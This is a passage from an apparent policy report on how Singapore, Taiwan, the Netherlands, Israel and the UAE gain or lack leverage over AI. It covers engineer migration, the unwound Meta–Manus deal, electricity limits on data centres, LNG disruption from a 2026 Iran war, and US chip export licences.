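US policy may do more to attract skilled workers to the five states than their own schemes. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. Officials later limited the fee to new applications for people outside the country. Pal and colleagues find that the share of American workers changing jobs who move abroad has risen from just under 3 per cent in 2021 to nearly 6 per cent, and that the Netherlands is becoming a leading destination.

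The United States still gains more AI authors and inventors than it loses, but its average net gain fell from 325 a month in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025. Part of the fall may be because fewer people are moving between countries. BCG found that international moves by people with doctorates fell by 19 per cent in a year.

### Manus and the limits of moving to Singapore

Chinese founders have reason to move to Singapore, where a company can raise American money and buy American AI services more easily than in Beijing, and its staff can still work in Mandarin. Manus was the most prominent company to try this. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched an AI agent, a program that browses the internet and writes reports for its user. That summer it laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company, according to ChinaTechNews.com's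 *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

Meta bought Singapore-based Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials opened a review, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that they had barred two founders from leaving China while it continued. In April Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase, as Chen and Woo reported for Reuters. By June Meta had cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026).

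In August former investors bought Manus back for $2 billion. Tencent, the Chinese internet group, took over the stake of the American firm Benchmark, which had been the largest shareholder, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). By September Manus was running independently again under its founders (Caixin, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses*, 2026).

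Meta, an American company, had a financial reason to obey a Chinese order about Manus, a Singaporean one. It earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024. If it feared losing a year of that revenue and thought that giving up Manus would cost at most the $2 billion it had paid, obeying was worthwhile at any chance of retaliation above about 11 per cent. Counting only profit, at 40 per cent of revenue, raises that threshold to about 28 per cent. China also had authority over Manus's founders once they were on its territory.

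Singapore had no evident part in the outcome. The founders could register their company there, but Singapore could not protect it from a government that claimed authority over its people and had leverage over its buyer. Founders who want to be out of Beijing's reach will probably decide to start abroad, before they have staff or technology in China. Singapore might still attract them, but it would be competing with California for people who have not yet built anything.

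### Can a state withhold its engineers?

Talent is arguably a weak lever. The Netherlands can refuse a licence for a machine, but no democracy can easily forbid its engineers to emigrate or work for a foreign company. In the credibility condition, the chance of a cutoff (*p*) is therefore close to zero, however much the employer would lose. Chatham House adds that middle powers often fail to keep the people they train. It cites the British AI company DeepMind, where a steady stream of researchers left for the United States after Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million.

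Governments sometimes restrict skilled people from helping other countries. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Beijing did something similar to the Manus founders. The United States had this power because many engineers in Chinese factories held American passports or green cards and wanted to keep them. Of the five countries, Taiwan has the rules most like the American one, and they apply mainly to China. Israel could in theory copy the American rule, but using it against Nvidia or Amazon would drive out the employers it wants to keep.

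The counterargument is that a team is hard to move, even though its members can leave one at a time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says staff turnover at the company's Israeli centre is 1 to 2 per cent a year. At 2 per cent turnover, about 82 per cent of a team remains after ten years, compared with about 20 per cent at 15 per cent turnover. Engineers who have worked together that long know why earlier designs failed, and much of that knowledge is unwritten.

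TSMC was willing to pay to move its know-how to Arizona, and the move took about four years. In 2023 the company delayed its first plant there by a year because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan. By late 2024 the plant's yield was reportedly as good as in Taiwan.

A rival can hire away part of a team. Liang Mong-song, a former senior research manager at TSMC, went to Samsung and then in 2017 to SMIC, reportedly bringing colleagues with him. SMIC began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019.

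The argument about dense teams is right about where they stay, but it does not show that the host country controls them. DeepMind's main office is still in London more than a decade after its sale, and Mellanox's engineers are still in Yokneam six years after theirs, but both answer to parent companies in California. A team that is expensive to move gives a government some room to tax and regulate the employer, and perhaps to ask for local investment. Nvidia has built a supercomputer in Israel and gives some startups access to it. But Israel's engineers have not given the country a say over where accelerators go or how developers test their models.

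### When AI does more of the engineering

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing part of their research. This could weaken the position of a state whose main asset is engineers, because a company that needs fewer people for each design can replace a foreign team more easily. The effect seems to start with younger workers. Pal and colleagues note that in the United States, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent from 2024, while employment in older groups kept growing. Countries that rely on multinationals to train their graduates may keep their senior engineers but have no younger ones to succeed them.

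If ten people with good AI systems can do the work of a hundred, a small population matters less, and Singapore or Israel could attempt projects that once needed a workforce the size of America's. But these small teams would need models and computing power from abroad, which a supplier can cut off much faster than a country can lose its engineers. The few people who can direct such work well would also become more valuable, and governments that want to hire them for their safety institutes would be bidding against companies with far more money.

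Skilled work in the five states is not equally exposed to AI. Chip design and software are largely text, code and simulation, which AI systems already handle well, so Israel's design centres are likely to be affected early. A TSMC process engineer or an ASML technician works with physical machines and learns from faults that may never have been documented. AI will help with that work too, but it needs the factory's data, and TSMC and ASML decide who sees that data.

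## Electricity as a limit on AI capacity

AI may let small teams do work that once took large ones, but only if they have enough computing power, which needs electricity. Of the five states, only the UAE has spare electricity. Singapore, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Israel would struggle to supply a data centre as large as those American developers now build.

### How many accelerators a gigawatt can run

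A common rule of thumb allows 2 kilowatts per accelerator. The chip draws about half, and the rest goes to its share of the server, network and cooling. At that rate, one gigawatt can power 500,000 accelerators, and 300 megawatts can power 150,000.

Two kilowatts per accelerator is now too low an estimate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 megawatts of IT power, which covers the computing hardware but not the cooling. The builder, Crusoe, designed each of the site's eight buildings for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, so each accelerator needs about 2.1 kilowatts before cooling. Epoch AI adds 20 per cent for cooling and other overheads at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and 40 per cent elsewhere, which brings the total to between 2.5 and 2.9 kilowatts. At 2.5 kilowatts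 each, a gigawatt runs 400,000 accelerators and 300 megawatts runs 120,000. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips reportedly draw about 2 kilowatts on their own, which would bring the total nearer to 4 kilowatts and reduce the number per gigawatt to about 250,000.

The largest site that Epoch AI tracks is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs accelerators for Anthropic. It has about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

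The power capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a 200-megawatt site would have been the world's largest about two years ago, but it now has a fifth of the power of the largest site.

Each generation of chips provides more compute from the same amount of electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that the 9 gigawatts planned for OpenAI's seven American sites will provide as much compute as 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022. That is 450 watts for each H100's worth of compute, whereas an actual H100 needs more than three times as much, including its server and cooling. Singapore could therefore multiply its compute by replacing old chips, without building new power stations, although everyone else can do the same.

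A one-gigawatt site running constantly uses 8.8 terawatt-hours a year. The table compares that with each state's approximate consumption.

| State | Electricity used in a year | Share that a one-gigawatt site would add |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 57 TWh | 15% |
| Israel | 78 TWh | 11% |
| Netherlands | 115 TWh | 8% |
| Taiwan | 285 TWh | 3% |

### Singapore's rationed permits

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW Data Centre Call for Application (DC-CFA2)*. By 2020, data centres were using about 7 per cent of the country's electricity. When the government lifted the pause, it made companies compete for a fixed amount of capacity, and it awarded 80 megawatts in 2023, according to Caillavet (2025), *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres*.

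A second round with stricter conditions opened in December 2025. Applicants had to draw at least half their power from approved green sources and use no more than 1.25 units of electricity in total for every unit that reaches the computers, according to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application*. The efficiency target is hard to meet in a tropical climate.

Singapore received more than 20 data-centre proposals. On 21 August 2026 the government provisionally gave 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, according to *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026), a fact sheet from the country's investment agency, EDB. All four must build on Jurong Island, an industrial zone where the government is planning a low-carbon data-centre park. The approved green power sources include biomethane, hydrogen, ammonia and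 solar panels built into walls. The first three are expensive and in short supply, so the green-power commitment may be the hardest for the operators to meet. EDB will consider whether to hold another round in 18 to 24 months.

Each 50-megawatt award could power 20,000 to 25,000 Blackwell accelerators, depending on whether it also has to cover cooling. The four together could power 80,000 to 100,000, about a fifth of what New Carlisle could power today.

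Singapore also aims to import about 6 gigawatts of low-carbon electricity by 2035, roughly a third of expected demand, from Indonesia, Cambodia, Vietnam and Australia. Indonesia is the largest planned source. Nearly all of the imports depend on undersea cables that have not yet been laid.

Much of the demand that Singapore turned away has gone to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021 and well over a gigawatt by 2024, counting sites that were planned or under construction. Singapore-based operators such as Princeton Digital Group and ST Telemedia built some of the sites. Under Liu and Turobov's distinction, Singapore gains headquarters-linked positions in Johor, while Malaysia gains the territorial ones.

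### The Dutch queue for the grid

The Netherlands does not have enough cables and substations to meet demand for electricity. In 2025, more than 10,000 large users were waiting for a new or larger grid connection. Data centres compete for capacity with factories, housing and public transport, and most users in the queue want power for purposes unrelated to AI.

The Netherlands also limits very large data centres through planning law. Meta planned one of about 200 megawatts on farmland at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, but dropped it in 2022 after local and national opposition. That year the government paused approvals for data centres that cover more than ten hectares and need at least 70 megawatts, which can power about 28,000 Blackwell accelerators. It later made the restriction permanent, except in two northern areas, Eemshaven and Middenmeer, where Google and Microsoft already had sites.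 The ban applies only to sites that meet both criteria, so a developer could in principle put more than 70 megawatts on a smaller plot if the grid operator would connect it.

Public projects are going ahead on a modest scale. According to *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), the Netherlands secured EU co-financing in 2025 for an "AI factory" (a publicly funded computing centre) in the Groningen region and wants a much larger one in South Holland.

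The queue for grid connections could harm Dutch influence more by slowing ASML than by keeping data centres out. In June 2022 the national grid operator, TenneT, stopped accepting new large users in North Brabant, the province where ASML has its main factory. The government will probably secure power for ASML because of the company's importance, but its many smaller local suppliers have a weaker case for special treatment.

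### Israel's own gas and isolated grid

Israel generates about 70 per cent of its electricity from gas, nearly all of it from its own offshore fields, so it doesn't depend on tankers. But no other country's grid can send it power in an emergency, and a proposed cable to Cyprus and Greece has been stalled for years. Israel must therefore keep enough spare power stations to cover any failure itself, and a data centre that used a tenth of the country's electricity would make that considerably harder.

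Israel's gas fields are also exposed to war. Israel shut the Tamar field for about five weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and two others, Leviathan and Karish, during its war with Iran in June 2025. Both times it maintained its electricity supply by using its remaining fields and other fuels, and it cut gas exports to Egypt.

Israel's AI sites are small by American standards. Nebius, a Dutch-registered cloud company that won the contract for Israel's national supercomputer, opened a site there with about 4,000 Blackwell accelerators, which need roughly 10 megawatts. Nvidia's planned research data centre near Yokneam would reportedly draw 30 megawatts.

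Israel's gas gives it leverage over Egypt. In 2025 Israel's energy minister held up a $35 billion export deal for months to get better terms at home, and the government approved the deal in December after pressure from Washington.

### Taiwan's imported fuel

Taiwan imports about 96 per cent of its energy, according to Energy Connects' *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). Liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that tankers can carry it, produced nearly 48 per cent of its electricity in 2025. About a third of that LNG came from Qatar, which therefore supplied the fuel for 16 per cent of Taiwan's electricity, as Simorre (2026) calculates in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, a study for the French institute Ifri.

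Taiwan became more dependent on LNG as it cut back coal and closed its nuclear plants. In an August 2025 referendum, most of those who voted backed restarting the Maanshan plant, but the 4.3 million yes votes fell short of the required 5 million or so, a quarter of all eligible voters. The state utility, Taipower, applied in March 2026 to renew Maanshan's licence anyway. Industry sources told Simorre that a restart would take from several months to a year and a half.

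TSMC uses almost 10 per cent of Taiwan's electricity, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. That is roughly 28 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as three one-gigawatt data centres running constantly. One reason is that each EUV machine draws more than a megawatt. The credit-rating agency S&P projected in 2024 that TSMC's share could reach 24 per cent by 2030.

Taiwan uses much of the electricity that could run AI accelerators to make them instead. Since 2024, Taipower has refused to connect data centres of more than 5 megawatts in the north of the island, where demand exceeds local supply. Five megawatts is enough to run about 2,000 Blackwell accelerators.

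### The Iran war and the tankers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran's retaliation all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and damaged the Ras Laffan complex, where Qatar liquefies its gas. State-owned QatarEnergy estimated that the damage had cut export capacity by 17 per cent and would take three to five years to repair. It declared force majeure, a legal release from contracts it could not fulfil, and in September extended it into November and early December (The National, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply*, 2026). In early November, tankers were leaving Ras Laffan at about half the pre-war rate, and ships in the strait were still coming under attack (gCaptain, *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels*, 2026).

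Neither Singapore nor Taiwan ran short of electricity. Singapore generates 95 per cent of its power from gas and expected about 9 per cent of that gas to come from Qatar in 2026, according to *Ministerial Statement on the impact of the Middle East situation on Singapore*, a speech by the minister for national security (Shanmugam, 2026). The price-reporting agency Argus cites trade data in which Qatar supplied nearly 47 per cent of Singapore's LNG in 2025. That figure covers only LNG, and about half of Singapore's gas comes by pipeline from Malaysia and Indonesia. Singapore also trades and re-exports LNG, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

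Singapore needed about one cargo a month to replace the lost gas, and by June the regulator had bought enough from Australia, the United States and Africa to last through 2026 (S&P Global's *Singapore secures LNG to replace Qatar supply through 2026, regulator says* (2026)). Singapore's power stations can also burn diesel. The government keeps the size of its fuel reserves secret because, as Shanmugam explained, an adversary could use the figure to work out Singapore's limits. Households paid 17 per cent more for electricity from July (Xinhua's *Singapore raises electricity, gas tariffs due to Mideast conflict* (2026)).

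In October Indonesia, short of fuel at home, cut its pipeline gas to Singapore by 9 per cent. Singapore's energy minister said the cut was less than 2 per cent of the power sector's daily gas demand (Ang, 2026, *Indonesia slashes gas exports to Singapore by 9%*). Indonesia restored full supply on 12 November (Begum, 2026, *Indonesia restored piped gas supply to S'pore on Nov 12*).

The amounts were small, but the responsible Indonesian minister, Bahlil Lahadalia, also said the government would review contracts with countries that did not "show respect" to Indonesia (Karyza (2026), in *Indonesia, Singapore at odds as gas export cut raises energy concerns*). The two governments were already arguing about smoke from Indonesian forest fires. Singapore can replace a little pipeline gas with LNG, but it could not easily replace several gigawatts of imported electricity, so there is reason to be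 cautious about the cables from Indonesia.

Taiwan had more LNG to replace. No Qatari cargo arrived in April or May, and American deliveries from March to May more than tripled from a year earlier, to 1.33 million tonnes, according to S&P Global. The spot price of LNG in north-east Asia rose from about $10 per million British thermal units to more than $25 at its peak. Taiwan's economics ministry expected the state importer, CPC, to spend an extra $6.5 billion on oil and gas by the middle of the year.

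Some of the cargoes that went to Taiwan had been bound for Japan and South Korea. According to Simorre, those countries reportedly cooperated, partly because they want Taiwan to keep making chips. This may be the clearest case of the chip industry helping Taiwan get something it needed in an emergency, but Taiwan also paid the market price, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

The government did not pass the higher fuel cost on to electricity users, including TSMC, which could easily have afforded a higher bill. Simorre points out that large industrial customers benefited along with households, so taxpayers paid part of the cost of powering the chip factories.

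Qatar also supplied about 86 per cent of Taiwan's helium, a gas that chip factories use for cooling and detecting leaks. TSMC kept producing because it has other suppliers and recycles much of its helium. Smaller chip makers without recycling equipment paid more and waited longer.

The war has tied Taiwan more closely to American gas. CPC will invest up to $4.4 billion in a project in Alaska and buy 6 million tonnes a year once it starts producing, according to Focus Taiwan's *CPC to invest up to US$4.4 billion in Alaska LNG project* (2026). That is about a quarter of Taiwan's current gas imports. Tankers from Alaska avoid the Gulf and the South China Sea, so the project reduces the risk that the war exposed. But Taiwan would also get a large share of its fuel from the United States, which already buys its chips and sells it weapons.

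Taiwan tried to use its gas purchases as leverage in July, when Papua New Guinea planned to close Taiwan's representative office there. CPC suspended spot purchases of Papua New Guinea's LNG, according to Focus Taiwan's *Diplomatic spat sees CPC halt spot LNG purchases from Papua New Guinea* (2026). Papua New Guinea had supplied nearly 8 per cent of Taiwan's LNG in 2025. With Qatari gas scarce, other Asian buyers would readily take those cargoes, so the suspension put little pressure on Papua New Guinea.

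### What a blockade would add

The war tested how well Taiwan could cope with losing one supplier while the sea around the island stayed open, but a Chinese blockade would cut off every supplier at once. Taiwan keeps about 11 days of gas, according to the Atlantic Council, and 40 days of coal, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*. Burning gas at half the normal rate would make it last 22 days, but Taiwan would have to replace or do without almost a quarter of its electricity. The government could supply chip factories first, leaving less electricity for homes and other businesses.

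Taiwan's position in any long confrontation is weakened because it has weeks of fuel, while its customers have months of chips in stock and in use. Simorre reports that during the crisis China's government claimed unification would solve Taiwan's shortages of electricity, gas and oil. However, short reserves support the silicon shield's second premise, that a blockade would stop the factories. This gives the United States a reason to act quickly, though few governments would want to rely on such a weakness.

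### Training at home and abroad

Does scarce power rule out training a frontier model? The time a run takes is roughly

time = operations ÷ (accelerators × speed × utilisation)

A Blackwell accelerator can do about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 10<sup>15</sup>. At that rate, the 20,000 accelerators in one of Singapore's 50-megawatt awards could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the Californian law, in about 58 days. The accelerators in all four awards together could complete it in about two weeks.

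A run a hundred times larger would take the four sites about four years, while a site with 500,000 accelerators would finish it in less than eight months. Singapore therefore has enough electricity to train a model that would count as frontier under that law, but not enough to keep up as developers scale. In practice, the operators will rent their space to many customers instead of giving all of it to one training run.

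A state with no large training site cannot inspect or tax one, or set conditions for its operation. Companies that train abroad are also subject to the law of the country where the servers are. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or trans-ship American AI chips, and it can change the terms for sites in Johor without consulting Singapore. Israeli developers that rent servers abroad are likewise subject to the host country's rules.

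### What scarce permits can buy

A shortage can also give some bargaining power to the government that rations the supply. Singapore received more than 20 proposals for four places, so it could demand efficient cooling, green power and research partnerships, which operators would probably not have offered where land and electricity were plentiful. It can also choose who builds. The 2023 winners included the Chinese operator GDS and a consortium with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. No Chinese company won a place in 2026, though the published criteria do not mention nationality and the reason may have been commercial.

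This bargaining power has limits. The four winners mostly own buildings and rent out space in them, so Singapore has not chosen the tenants who will run AI models there. None of the conditions that EDB describes concerns how those tenants train or test their models. Singapore could add such a condition in a future round, but tenants could rent in Johor instead if the burden outweighed the benefits of being in Singapore.

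Other AI work needs very little power. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained an early SEA-LION model on 256 accelerators in 22 days. With servers and cooling, they would have drawn about a quarter of a megawatt, or 0.5% of a single 2026 award. Low (2025) argues in *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly* that Singapore was right to focus on applying and governing AI, since its size and climate make it a poor place to compete in computing power.

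Testing models takes even less electricity. A full rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators, enough to run most large models, draws less than 200 kilowatts with cooling. When a developer lets outside testers use a model over the internet, the electricity comes from the developer's own data centre. Singapore has enough power to test every frontier model, but it would need the agreement of the companies that own them.

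## Chips under US licence in the UAE and Singapore

The UAE has the spare electricity that Singapore lacks, but it needs accelerators to use it for AI, and the US government decides who in the UAE may buy them. On 19 November 2026 the United States also began requiring licences for accelerators sold to most companies in Singapore, citing the risk that the chips would end up in China.

### How a US licence works

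The company exporting the chips applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The exporter may be Nvidia, a server maker such as Dell, or an American cloud company moving its own equipment abroad. The application lists the chips, the company that will receive them and everyone who will use them. The departments of State, Defense and Energy can object or ask for conditions. The buyer's government has no formal role in the decision, although it may lobby or offer assurances.

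A licence application takes little time to complete, but the review can take months. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a July rule published in the Federal Register, estimates that each application takes about half an hour and that 50 fewer applications a year would save $950.

Licence conditions are usually confidential, but a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China gives an idea of them. According to the Federal Register, the buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over the internet. For each type of chip, the seller may ship at most half as many units to China as it ships to US customers. The Commerce Department required security measures and regular reports when it let the Emirati AI company G42 buy chips in November 2025.

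Sellers do much of the checking. They must identify the customer, report shipments and keep records for five years. BIS also stations officers abroad, including in the UAE, who can visit data centres to check that the servers are there. It had about a dozen of these officers worldwide in 2025, so they can inspect at most a small share of shipments.

BIS can change, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. Revoking it stops further deliveries but does not turn off chips that are already running. After the sale, moving an accelerator to another country, or passing it to another company in the same country, can also require a new licence. A government that seized a data centre would get working machines but very probably no replacements.

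### From three tiers to separate terms

The United States began requiring licences for chip exports to the UAE in late 2023 because it was worried about the country's technology ties with China. According to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, the requirement halted or delayed major Gulf projects, and Chinese companies then offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

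The Biden administration's three-tier diffusion rule of January 2025 extended the licence requirement to every country except close allies. Countries in the middle tier had quotas, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could buy almost none of the controlled chips. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the rule also controlled exports of the parameters of certain advanced closed models.

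The Washington Examiner gives the quota as 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, through 2027. That is close to the ceiling of about 320,000 for a single specially approved operator in one country. The ordinary allowance for a whole country was about 50,000. Large American cloud companies could exceed the quotas, but could place no more than 7 per cent of their capacity in any one middle-tier country.

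The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes. The administration did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months, and companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) gives Singapore and the UAE as examples of where such buyers may be based.

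The rule of 19 November 2026 repealed most of the diffusion rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also added licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller reports the sale.

| State | Tier in January 2025 | Who needs a licence in December 2026 |
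|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Top | Only buyers with a Chinese parent or another restricted buyer or use |
| Taiwan | Top | The same |
| Israel | Middle | The same |
| Singapore | Middle | Most buyers without an American parent |
| United Arab Emirates | Middle | Everyone except the government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies |

Israel gained most from the end of the tiers because it went from a quota to no general restriction. In July 2026, the United States moved the UAE up into a group of favoured countries that includes the Netherlands but not Israel, Singapore or Taiwan, though only approved buyers in the UAE get the benefits.

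The November rule also closed a gap that had let Chinese companies use restricted chips legally. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent accelerators in Singapore or Malaysia that it could not buy.

Sellers now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-owned customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. A Blackwell accelerator does about 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 40,000, and 300 of them reach the limit. Networked sites count together, so an operator cannot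 avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

### What the UAE traded for chips

The UAE made its bargain through G42, a company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies, but under American pressure it agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems and sold its Chinese shareholdings, including a stake in ByteDance. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

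The larger deal came in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus, starting with one gigawatt, and put G42 in charge of a consortium with American partners. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. It will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters describes the deal as giving the UAE access to Nvidia chips and other American technology in return for cutting AI ties with China and investing in Stargate's US data centres.

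Much less capacity exists than the two governments announced. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that G42 had completed the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, which is 4 per cent of the planned campus. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the buildings were only entering the commissioning phase, so none of that capacity was yet in regular use.

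Approved chip numbers are also far below the headline figure of up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, reported in Particle.news' news summary *Trump Finalizes AI Export Deals with Gulf States*. Press reports in 2025 said G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. If all 500,000 were Blackwells, they would need about 1.25 gigawatts of power, six times what the first two buildings provide.

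In autumn 2025 the Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 Nvidia A100s, a model from 2020. That is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The department then allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 Blackwells. Companies on the approved list have not needed licences since July 2026, so there is no longer an official total to compare with the promise.

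The July list has two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, and eight American ones: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can ask to join it. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Emirati government agencies are exempt from licensing, but Emirati state-owned companies are not.

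The American companies' approval has no end date, but G42's and Core42's expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. The rule requires them to become American companies by then or apply again. The UAE's national security adviser runs G42, and few governments would accept such a condition for a company run by so senior an official. If the companies choose the first option, the servers will stay in Abu Dhabi, but the UAE's most important AI company will be legally American.

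The UAE also promised in 2025 to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Matching the full five-gigawatt campus would cost $190 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt. But "finance" is a loose word that might cover a loan or a minority stake.

### Why the controls loosened in July

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that chip exports had stalled before the July rule, and that it is unclear what the United States got for relaxing its controls.

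The rule's stated reason is the UAE's key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war with Iran, though it also mentions trade and investment. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the change to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran. The rule also made it easier to export military equipment and satellites. The UAE had offered power and capital for more than a year before the controls changed, so its help in the war may have mattered more than the campus.

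Senator Elizabeth Warren suspects another motive for the rule. BIS promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. Warren called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify. The connection justifies questions but does not establish that the investment influenced the rule.

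### Data centres within range of Iran

Before the war, some Gulf officials hoped that hosting American AI companies would bring American protection. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* described the idea as untested and quoted Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies".

In March 2026 Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

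Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising its plans and would probably build a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus of 26 square kilometres. The first phase would stay where it is, with extra protection. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, missile and drone interceptors, and sites inside the mountains of Fujairah and Ras Al Khaimah for the most sensitive data. G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned.

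Spreading chips across several sites limits what one missile can destroy, but each site then needs its own backup power, cooling and defences. Developers also prefer to train models at one very large site, although networking products such as Nvidia's Israeli-designed Spectrum-XGS can link separate sites. The attacks weaken the UAE's offer, and a licence cannot fix this, because the American partners can now weigh the cheap power against the cost of defending the site.

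The UAE hoped that hosting American companies would help protect it. Their presence did not keep Iranian missiles away and probably drew some of them, but the United States did reward the UAE afterwards.

### The argument in Washington

American critics of the Gulf deals worry first that China will gain access to the chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes two ways this could happen. Someone could move the chips to China, or Chinese companies could use them remotely. Remote use seems the greater risk, because racks in a data centre that Microsoft or OpenAI operates are hard to steal unnoticed. The November rule sets a new limit on Chinese-owned customers at data centres everywhere, but this reduces the risk only if operators find out who really owns their customers.

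Critics also object that the deals put valuable technology in a dangerous region. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* doubts that exporting so much technology with military uses will make the Middle East more stable. The attacks on Amazon's data centres strengthened this objection. If developers came to rely on several gigawatts of data centre capacity in Abu Dhabi, Iran could damage American AI services without reaching the United States.

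Supporters of exports reply that the Gulf states will build AI systems anyway and that the United States should want them to use American ones. The American Security Project argues that the earlier controls ceded influence over the Gulf's AI sector to China, which could then use its systems there for surveillance. The Columbia article, despite its worries, also says it is fair to question whether the Biden administration's restrictions worked.

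The strength of this reply depends on what China could supply. Huawei has a small share of the market, and Chinese developers want more chips than it can make, so Huawei could not have supplied enough chips for a 5-gigawatt campus. China can easily supply software and open-weight models, which need no factory. The case for exports is therefore stronger for cloud services and models than for hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

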